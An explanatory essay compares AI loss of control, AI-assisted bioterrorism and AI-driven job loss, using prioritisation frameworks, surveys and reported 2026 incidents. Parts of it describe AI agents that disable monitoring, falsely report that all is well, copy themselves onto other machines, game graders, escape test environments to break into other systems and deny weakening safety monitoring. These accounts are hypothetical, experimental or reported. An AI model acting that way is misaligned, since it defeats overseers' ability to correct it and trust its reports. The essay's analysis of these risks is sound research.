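# Which technology risk is the most pressing? AI safety, bioterrorism, AI-driven job loss and other dangers compared

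## What does it mean to call a problem the most pressing?

Technology risk is the possibility that a tool or technique will do serious harm because it fails, because of how people use it, or because of how it changes society. Researchers, charities and governments compare these risks because they have limited money and skilled staff. Much of that comparison now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), especially general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about biology. The main candidates for the most pressing risk are AI systems that escape human control, bioterrorism, and mass job loss caused by AI. Some people argue instead for cyberattacks or the concentration of power.

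People rank technology risks differently partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they mean different things by "pressing". The most pressing risk can be the one with the largest expected harm, the one with the nearest deadline, or the one where an extra dollar or worker would do the most good. These may or may not be the same risk.

### The three main candidates

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that misleads a customer therefore does not qualify. In a hypothetical case that would, a company lets AI agents (systems that carry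 out long tasks on their own) run its data centres. Training has rewarded the agents for keeping services online, which they cannot do if engineers shut them down. The agents disable the monitoring software, report that all is well, and copy themselves onto rented machines elsewhere. When the engineers notice, they have no list of the copies and no way to switch them off. Researchers have seen parts of this scenario in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

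"AI safety" is work that aims to prevent severe harm from AI systems. In comparisons with bioterrorism and unemployment, the term mostly means preventing loss of control, and people often use it to refer to the danger itself.

Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a pathogen by a group or individual to cause harm. The definition excludes natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, though many of the same defences help against all three. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a deliberately vague scenario. A biotechnology company shares an AI model for designing medicines with approved researchers, and within weeks someone leaks it. An extremist group that has failed for years to engineer a virus, for lack of expertise, uses the model to design one and to get round the controls on raw materials. The virus has a long incubation period and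 spreads for months before anyone detects it, and millions die. A sufficiently skilled group could do the same without AI, so bioterrorism is a candidate in its own right as well as one of the dangers of AI.

AI-driven job loss is a lasting loss of paid work because AI does the work more cheaply or better. Suppose an insurer hands its claims department to AI at a tenth of the cost. Its competitors must do the same or lose their customers. The dismissed staff apply for work in bookkeeping and customer service, but employers there have also switched to AI. The definition excludes a clerk who finds a comparable job after six months out of work, because that clerk has suffered from an ordinary disruption of the labour market.

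In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing around 2027. A national security adviser might fear that the country has hostile goals of its own. Or the country might be obedient, like a mercenary force, and terrorists might hire it. Even if it posed neither danger and traded peacefully with everyone, it might still put much of the world out of work by being so good at everything. The country stands for AI, and the three cases distinguish harm from AI itself, harm by people using AI, and harm from AI working exactly as intended.

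Other classifications follow roughly the same lines. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control under malfunctions, biological weapons under malicious use and labour-market effects under systemic risks, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks similarly. The categories sometimes overlap. Someone could deliberately build an AI system to evade control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting economic, political or military dominance through AI, as a systemic risk, while Amodei's essay treats it as a form of misuse. The division is still useful because a remedy for one kind of harm may do nothing for another. A perfectly obedient AI, for example, would remove the danger of loss of control, but it would help a terrorist who got past its owner's restrictions, and it would take just as many jobs.

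### How bad is bad?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Hendrycks and colleagues give a permanent dystopia as an example without extinction. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of that, with no agreed threshold. One study may set the threshold at a million deaths and another at a tenth of the world's population, so an estimate of "catastrophic risk" means little without its threshold.

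The distinction between a catastrophe and an existential catastrophe matters more if future generations count. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from a nonprofit that advises people on their careers, compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. If only people alive today count, the second is about 1% worse. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born will think it vastly worse, though how much those generations should count is disputed. The virus in the story above would be a catastrophe if it killed millions, but an existential one only if humanity could never recover. Mass unemployment, however severe, would not be existential unless it led to harm humanity could never recover from.

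### Three senses of "pressing"

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of an event that kills a billion people amounts to 10 million expected deaths. A 50% chance of an event that kills 10 million amounts to 5 million. On this measure the unlikely event is the more pressing of the two, even though it will probably never happen. (Both probabilities have to cover the same period. A risk per year and a risk per century cannot go side by side.)

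Two risks that both kill people can be compared by deaths, but comparing a pandemic with mass unemployment requires an exchange rate between lives and livelihoods. The choice of rate can decide which risk ranks higher, even before considering their probabilities. In the scoring table of 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction counts the same as $10 trillion of extra world output a year, or 100 million years of healthy life saved each year. The organisation calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and says they depend heavily on values, but anyone who ranks job loss above or below extinction is using such a rate, even if they don't state it.

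A deadline is the last date on which action still works, and it can fall long before the harm. Stockpiles of protective equipment have to exist before a pathogen spreads. Bengio and colleagues think that managing loss of control could also take substantial preparation. But a government can extend support for displaced workers as job losses appear, though delay does some harm. Arguments about deadlines therefore depend heavily on forecasts of AI progress. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, could be one to two years away, though he allowed that it might take considerably longer. Someone who accepts the short forecast has more reason to hurry than someone who expects the same systems in 2050.

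In the remaining sense, the most pressing problem is the one where an additional contribution would make the most difference. This sense matters to people such as a donor with $1 million or a graduate choosing a career, who cannot solve any of these problems alone. Their contribution may make little difference to an enormous problem if thousands of people already work on it.

### The formula and a worked example

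The usual method for estimating that difference splits it into three parts. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, devised the framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with researchers at Oxford. In symbols:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first bracket, scale, is how much good it would do to solve the problem or a given share of it. The second, tractability, is how much of the problem a given increase in resources would solve. 80,000 Hours calls this solvability. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same here as a certainty of solving 10% of it. The third, neglectedness, is higher when a problem has fewer resources for its size, because an extra dollar is a larger percentage increase when a problem receives little money.

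In an invented example, solving problem A would save 1,000,000 life-years (a life-year is one more year of life for one person), and solving problem B would save 500,000. Problem A already receives $1 billion, and problem B receives $100 million. For both, each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem.

An extra $1 million raises A's resources by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of A and saves 100 of the 1,000,000 life-years at stake. The same $1 million raises B's resources by 1%, which solves 0.1% of B and saves 500 of the 500,000 life-years at stake. The money does five times as much good in B, even though B is half the size of A, because A already has ten times the funding.

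We can add a smaller problem, C, that becomes unsolvable at the end of the year. It is worth 40,000 life-years, receives $20 million, and responds to money at the same rate.

| Problem | Life-years saved if solved | Current resources | Last date for action | Life-years gained from an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | $1 billion | none in sight | 100 |
| B | 500,000 | $100 million | none in sight | 500 |
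| C | 40,000 | $20 million | end of this year | 200 |

A does the most expected harm, B is the best use of the next $1 million, and C has the nearest deadline. A sensible donor may still fund C first because of its deadline. Suppose the donor has $1 million this year and another $1 million next year, and B has room for only one more $1 million project, which can wait. If the donor funds B now, only A will be left next year, because C's deadline will have passed. That order saves 600 life-years, while funding C now and B next year saves 700.

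Personal fit also matters to someone choosing what to work on. 80,000 Hours rates an exceptional fit two points above a reasonable one, on a scale where two points mean ten times the impact. By that scoring, a person exceptionally suited to A but only reasonably suited to B should work on A, because the tenfold advantage in fit outweighs B's fivefold advantage on the other factors combined.

### Risk registers

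Governments and companies more often use a risk register, a list on which officials grade each danger's likelihood and impact, commonly from 1 to 5, and multiply the two grades. This is close to expected harm and to the stated purpose of Bengio and colleagues, which is to let institutions act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of risks. If A and B were equally likely, a register would rank A above B or level with it. The $1 billion spent on A and the $100 million spent on B would not affect the score. Some registers grade the danger that remains after existing precautions, so their scores reflect what past spending has achieved, but still not what the next million dollars would add.

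Multiplying the grades in a risk register can underrate rare, extreme dangers. The grades usually stand for wide bands, and multiplying them distorts the result if each step up means ten times the probability or ten times the deaths. For example, likelihood might run from 0.01% (grade 1) to near certainty (grade 5), and impact from 100 deaths (grade 1) to a million (grade 5). A 0.01% chance of a million deaths and a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths both amount to 100 expected deaths, but the first scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the second scores 3 × 3 = 9. Adding the grades gives 6 in both cases, and 80,000 Hours adds its scores for this reason.

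Risk registers still make sense for governments. A ministry responsible for floods, blackouts and epidemics needs a list of what to prepare for, and it cannot drop a risk because that risk is already well funded. A donor deciding where to give a single sum can pass over well-funded risks and choose one where the money is needed more.

### Objections to the formula

The formula is true by definition. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* points out that the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar on both sides. Critics object to how people estimate its terms, and above all to the habit of treating low spending as a sign that extra money will do a lot of good.

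That habit depends on returns that diminish smoothly. In the example, 1% more money solved 0.1% of either problem whatever its budget, so every doubling of resources would solve about the same share, roughly 7%. Many problems don't follow this pattern. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where each dollar paid to haulers removes about as much as the last. If A and B were piles of trash that each cost $10 billion to clear, an extra $1 million would solve 0.01% of either one. That is 100 life-years for A and 50 for B, so the money would do more good on A, regardless of the existing budgets. Other work has a threshold, such as a vaccine trial that needs $50 million and may yield nothing for the first $1 million.

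80,000 Hours replies that people take the best opportunities first, so returns usually diminish across a whole problem area, while increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation. This is reasonable for global health, where donors have decades of results, but closer to an assumption for loss of control, where there is no completed case from which to estimate returns. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. The organisation partly agrees, accepting that low spending is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. Research on the causes of ageing, for example, gets little money partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

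The scores also rely on guesswork. Budgets can be looked up, more or less, but tractability requires a forecast of what research or policy will achieve, and 80,000 Hours calls it the hardest factor to score. Errors also multiply. If each of the three factors might be three times too high, the product might be 27 times too high, which is far more than B's fivefold lead over A. The organisation advises taking the totals with "a lot of salt". It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, which is a hundredfold difference, and treats three points or less (about thirtyfold) as nearer to a close call. B leads A by 1.4 points. The case for the method is that real problems often differ by far more than that, so even crude measurement can improve on intuition, and that written guesses are easier to challenge than unwritten ones. Both points seem right, though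 scoring can also make an opinion the author already held look more authoritative.

The objection about boundaries is, to my mind's eye of the arithmetic, the hardest to shake off.

Suppose that one part of A accounts for 300,000 of its life-years but receives only $50 million of its $1 billion. An extra $1 million for that part is a 2% increase, which solves 0.2% of it and saves 600 life-years. This part of A ranks above B, although only the definition of the problem has changed. The earlier figure of 100 was correct for money spread across A in the same proportions as existing money, but no careful donor would spread it that way. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that well-chosen narrow problems score higher than broad ones, and that a motivated person could raise or lower a problem's score by redefining it. A worse error is to take the scale from the broad problem and the budget from the narrow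 one, which would credit the same $1 million with 2,000 life-years, twenty times the figure for A as a whole.

The remedy is to define each problem once, use that definition for all three factors, and compare problems of similar breadth. This is difficult with real budgets because the result depends on which spending is counted. 80,000 Hours puts all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year and spending aimed at worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion, a ratio of at least 160 to 1. Counting only philanthropy, it gives $6–10 billion for climate and $1 billion for pandemic prevention, a ratio of between 6 and 10 to 1. Estimates of how many people work on AI safety also depend on what is counted. The organisation's figure of about 1,000 covers work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and control, and it would be larger if it included the engineers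 who make commercial AI products reliable.

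## How likely is it that humans lose control of AI?

Humans have never permanently lost control of an AI system, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases. People instead base their estimates on an argument about how companies build AI, on the behaviour of current models, and on the judgement of researchers. These estimates range from negligible to above 50%.

### The argument, step by step

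The argument for ranking loss of control first begins with how developers train AI agents. They partly use reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to high scores. The grader scores results and can't directly observe the agent's aims. Suppose a coding agent's score is the share of tests its program passes. An agent that aims to write working software and one that aims only to pass the tests will usually score the same. But if agents can tamper with the tests, the one that aims only to pass them will score higher, and training will strengthen the wrong aim.

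Good evidence supports part of the argument that humans could lose control of AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that coordinated to cheat on their tasks in the summer of 2026. Models may also cheat on the tests that companies use to measure good behaviour. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to game those tests. It remains conjecture that a habit of cheating will grow into lasting goals that conflict with what people want. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger judged most current models "pretty well aligned" and said the worry was about future ones.

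Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power. It cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with extra money, computing power and access. A hypothetical agent has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will stop it first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 90% = 72%, and disabling the off switch raises that to 90%. Training that rewards only success will favour disabling the switch, unless the grader notices and marks the agent down.

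Bengio and colleagues describe models that switched off simulated oversight in the laboratory. These models fit this pattern, though they had been instructed to reach a goal "at all costs". There is less evidence that agents switch off oversight without such instructions. The argument depends on agents doing so across many tasks and hiding it for a long time, which is still conjecture.

AI systems also increasingly build other AI systems. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by 80,000 Hours, describes a loop in which AI becomes good enough to do most AI research and helps build better AI faster, which then speeds up the research again. Safety testing could fall behind as a result. If evaluators need two months to test a model, they can keep up with a new generation every year but not every month. As an early sign of this loop, 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic built a commercial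 product in under two weeks by having its coding agent write most of the code. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities outrunning control. It is unknown whether the loop would keep accelerating.

The last step in the argument is that losing control could be irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents, but they cannot do so if the first serious accident removes their ability to make corrections. The engineers in the data-centre example had already lost that ability, and their position would be worse if hospitals and power grids had come to depend on the escaped agents. No incident so far has come close to an irreversible loss of control, so this step is supported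 only by reasoning.

Anyone who accepts the argument has to accept all four steps, and the probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 41% chance. At 50% per step it has about 6%, and at 20% per step it has 0.16%. Two people can disagree moderately about each step and end up more than 250 times apart. (The product can also be too low, because this chain is only one route. Agents could escape control without any automation of AI research.)

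### The incidents of 2026

Until this year most of the evidence came from staged experiments. Then companies began to disclose cases in which agents had affected real organisations.

In the best-known incident, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet, and about 700 agents then broke into the systems of another AI firm, Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI and should you be worried?* (2026). They were trying to complete the test. By Fortune's count, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought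 this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's disclosures include figures that seem to conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of the model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). But when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, it found four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one per 120 million records, and nothing else as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

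Neither figure measures how often an AI model fails in ordinary use. The 43 runs were hacking exercises with the internet switched on and the usual safeguards switched off, conditions that both encouraged overstepping and made it possible. In most of the 481 million records, the model had no such opportunity. The search also looked for signs of internet access, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents. Estimating the rate for ordinary work would require a count of the occasions on which a model could have overstepped, which the search did not provide.

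The incidents are real evidence that agents will take harmful intermediate steps to finish a task and sometimes hide them. They are weaker evidence about whether agents have lasting goals, because companies had deliberately removed safeguards to see what the models could do, and the tests called for breaking into systems. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this false. A model that attacks a target it has been led to think is fake may have shown poor judgement, but it has not shown a wish to escape. Agents could still cause harm without any hostile goal. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals.

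### METR's reviews and the growth of capabilities

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined how much protection the companies actually have. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger of "misalignment in high-stakes settings", meaning alignment failures where a mistake could do great harm. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). The limitations Anthropic listed included the possibility that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed and might recognise tests more often than it thought.

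METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. The reviewers put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

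A risk that is low because models are weak will not stay low as they get stronger, and they are getting stronger quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) tracks the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. If the trend held, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six months.

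That projection should be treated with caution because most of the tasks involve software, and succeeding half the time is far from reliable. In June, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task. But models seem close to that level. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

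Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. The evaluators added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-documented survey of the field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. A subset of 1,321 received a question about how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question did not specify a time frame. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according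 to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026).

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. A few very high answers pull the mean above the median, because no answer can go below 0% to offset them. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.4%, close to the real figures. The two highest answers would make up almost three-quarters of the sum.

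The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean makes more sense for estimating expected harm, because expected harm is proportional to the probability. This assumes that every respondent's opinion deserves equal weight. If the outcome were always extinction and 8 billion people were alive, the median risk of 5% would amount to 400 million expected deaths and the mean risk of 16.2% to 1.3 billion.

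Critics doubt that the survey's sample was representative. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are reliable, and AI Impacts itself treats them as rough estimates. People who have barely considered a question may pick 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

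*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, RAI UK's analysis of thousands of written answers to open questions, found mostly worries that were more immediate and social than extinction. This is compatible with the numerical estimates, because a researcher can give a 5% chance of catastrophe when asked for a number and still spend more time worrying about misinformation.

The 2023 answers also predate the AI agents of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That suggests growing unease, but the question was about policy, and someone could favour a slowdown whether they thought the risk was 2% or 50%.

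Some prominent researchers now give far higher figures. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News (2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The reason given was the first step of the argument above, that training rewards high scores instead of real help and models are learning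 to game the grading.

These statements can't be compared directly, because "high risk" is not a number and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. They also don't come from a random sample, since worried researchers have more reason to speak out. But Christiano and Irving know the technology well, and their warnings deserve more weight than the number of people giving them would suggest. Forecasters whose accuracy has been measured have generally given lower figures than AI specialists.

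### Do investors pay for the danger itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, also consider the threat "uniquely pressing" because a significant part of the world's economy goes into making AI more capable. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, they note that investors don't put tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses, and no supervirus engineer earns a salary of millions. They add that AI becomes more profitable up to some unknown critical threshold, after which it kills everyone. They compare this to a nuclear industry in which more enriched uranium always earns more money, until at some unknown level it ignites the atmosphere.

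The contrast with pathogens is mostly right. Governments have paid for biological weapons, but no commercial market rewards making a virus deadlier every year. The market for AI does reward greater capability, and if danger rises with capability, that leaves less time to prevent a disaster, even if no one intends harm. Whether danger does rise with capability depends on the four steps. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident in those steps. They think a child born in the United States today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school, which implies a risk of about 50% or higher.

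One reply is that some of the money investors spend on making AI more powerful also makes it more reliable and obedient, because a company can't sell an agent that ignores instructions or breaks into a customer's suppliers. There is some evidence for this. Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Pathogens have no customers, so there is no comparable commercial pressure to make them safer.

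The reply is strongest for failures that customers can see, and weak for a model that behaves well only until it no longer has to, because such a model would sell well until then. A company also stands to lose much less than the world as a whole. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy it and do $100 trillion of damage in total. Its owners face an expected loss of $10 billion, while the world's expected loss is $1 trillion. The owners therefore have a reason to spend up to $10 billion on prevention, a hundredth of what would be worth spending. Competition lowers that figure further, since a company that pauses alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. The commercial demand for reliability thus weakens the Yudkowsky–Soares argument but doesn't defeat it.

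### The sceptics' case

Sceptics object that the scenarios are vague about what would kill people. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk equals hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Everyone is exposed, but "AI" is too loose a term to be a hazard, and when anyone describes how people would die, the hazard turns out to be a virus or a nuclear weapon. Whether an engineered virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists rather than AI experts. If such a virus is possible, someone may eventually build it without AI, just later. On this view, the sensible response is to strengthen public health and nuclear disarmament, which would help whatever the cause.

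Much of this is right, and defences against pathogens would remove one of the ways an AI system could do harm. But a capable agent, unlike a virus, can change its plan when people respond, so blocking the routes one at a time may not be enough. Defenders of the argument often say that anyone can predict that a much stronger chess player will win, even though nobody can predict the moves. The comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas humans start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the army. If nobody can predict how an AI system would win, the claim is also very hard to test, which was the original complaint. Sauvik Das, who works on AI and security at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets media attention out of proportion to its likelihood.

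The feedback loop is also unproven. Peter Slattery, a researcher at MIT who takes the danger seriously, told the same outlet that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about whether it is feasible. One reason for doubt is that the parts of research AI can't speed up would limit the overall gain. Suppose AI does 90% of research work a hundred times faster, while the other 10%, such as waiting for large experiments to run, goes at the old speed. Work that used to take 100 days would take 10.9, so research as a whole would be only about nine times faster. Making the AI a million times faster would raise that only to about ten. The slow part may also grow if each new improvement is harder to find than the last. This limit makes the loop less alarming than an endless one, but research nine times faster would still fit ten years of progress into about 13 months, which could be too quick for the people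 doing the checking.

An AI system trying to take control would also face physical and institutional limits. AI runs on chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for. Benthall argues that any serious study of AI domination would examine those supply chains, how easily people could sabotage them, and who would cover the costs during a takeover. Institutions slow things down too, and Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. These limits would seriously hinder an AI system that turned openly against people while it still depended on them. They would be much less of a hindrance to one that kept doing useful work, because its owners would keep paying for its chips and electricity.

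## How likely is bioterrorism, and how much does AI add to it?

Unlike loss of control, bioterrorism has a historical record. Terrorists have used biological agents for decades and have killed very few people with them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, cites nine deaths from 1970 to 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001.

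Lists of attacks differ in length because their compilers count different things. *From pandemics to preparedness* lists 33 attacks over the same fifty years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* lists 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Of those, only the anthrax letters killed anyone, and many of the others were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt no one.

Biological weapons are hard to make, and few people want them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, failed several times with biological agents and turned to sarin, a nerve gas. A contagious disease would also kill the attackers' own supporters, which deters most groups with a cause. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*,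 yet attacks have stayed extremely rare, so skill alone doesn't produce them.

Experts have also overestimated the danger before. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, they put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Biological attacks killed at most a handful of people in that time.

But the record is a poor guide to the worst case. No terrorist has yet succeeded with a contagious pathogen, and a single success could kill many thousands of times more people than all past attacks combined. Fifty years without such an attack is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a terrorist epidemic were 0.15% a year, there would be a 93% chance of getting through fifty years without one. At 1% a year, the chance would still be 61%. We can hardly distinguish these two rates from the record, and the gap between them is about as large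 as the increase Righetti thinks AI could cause.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Because there is so little history to go on, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for estimates in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). (Large language models are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. If the annual chance stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

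Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's model o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

The experts' earlier answers don't establish that they now put the risk at 1.5%. Someone who didn't expect AI to pass the test until the 2030s, and who had to imagine it passing within a year or so, was probably imagining faster progress in general, with other dangerous abilities arriving at the same time. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that a later panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists answered a similar question after o3's result, and the median was again 0.3%. The panel disagreed widely, and the middle half of its answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. "Human-caused"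 in this survey also covers accidental leaks from laboratories, so the figure for deliberate attacks must be lower, but nobody asked for it separately.

### The Active Site trial

An AI model that does well on a written test may not be much help to a beginner in a laboratory. The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The only training was in safety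 and, for four hours, in how to use AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks that stand in for building a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

AI made no detectable difference to the main result, but the trial was too small to detect a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with only nine successes in total, one or two lucky participants could change the outcome. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of showing it.

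The more detailed results mildly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large boost from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

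These results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Biosecurity experts did worse, and virologists did worst, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence about who forecasts best in general. But it does suggest being cautious about specialists' intuitions on what beginners can do, which many forecasts of AI-assisted bioterrorism rely on.

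After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold gain in success to only about double the risk, which makes sense if the main constraint is how few people want to start an epidemic.

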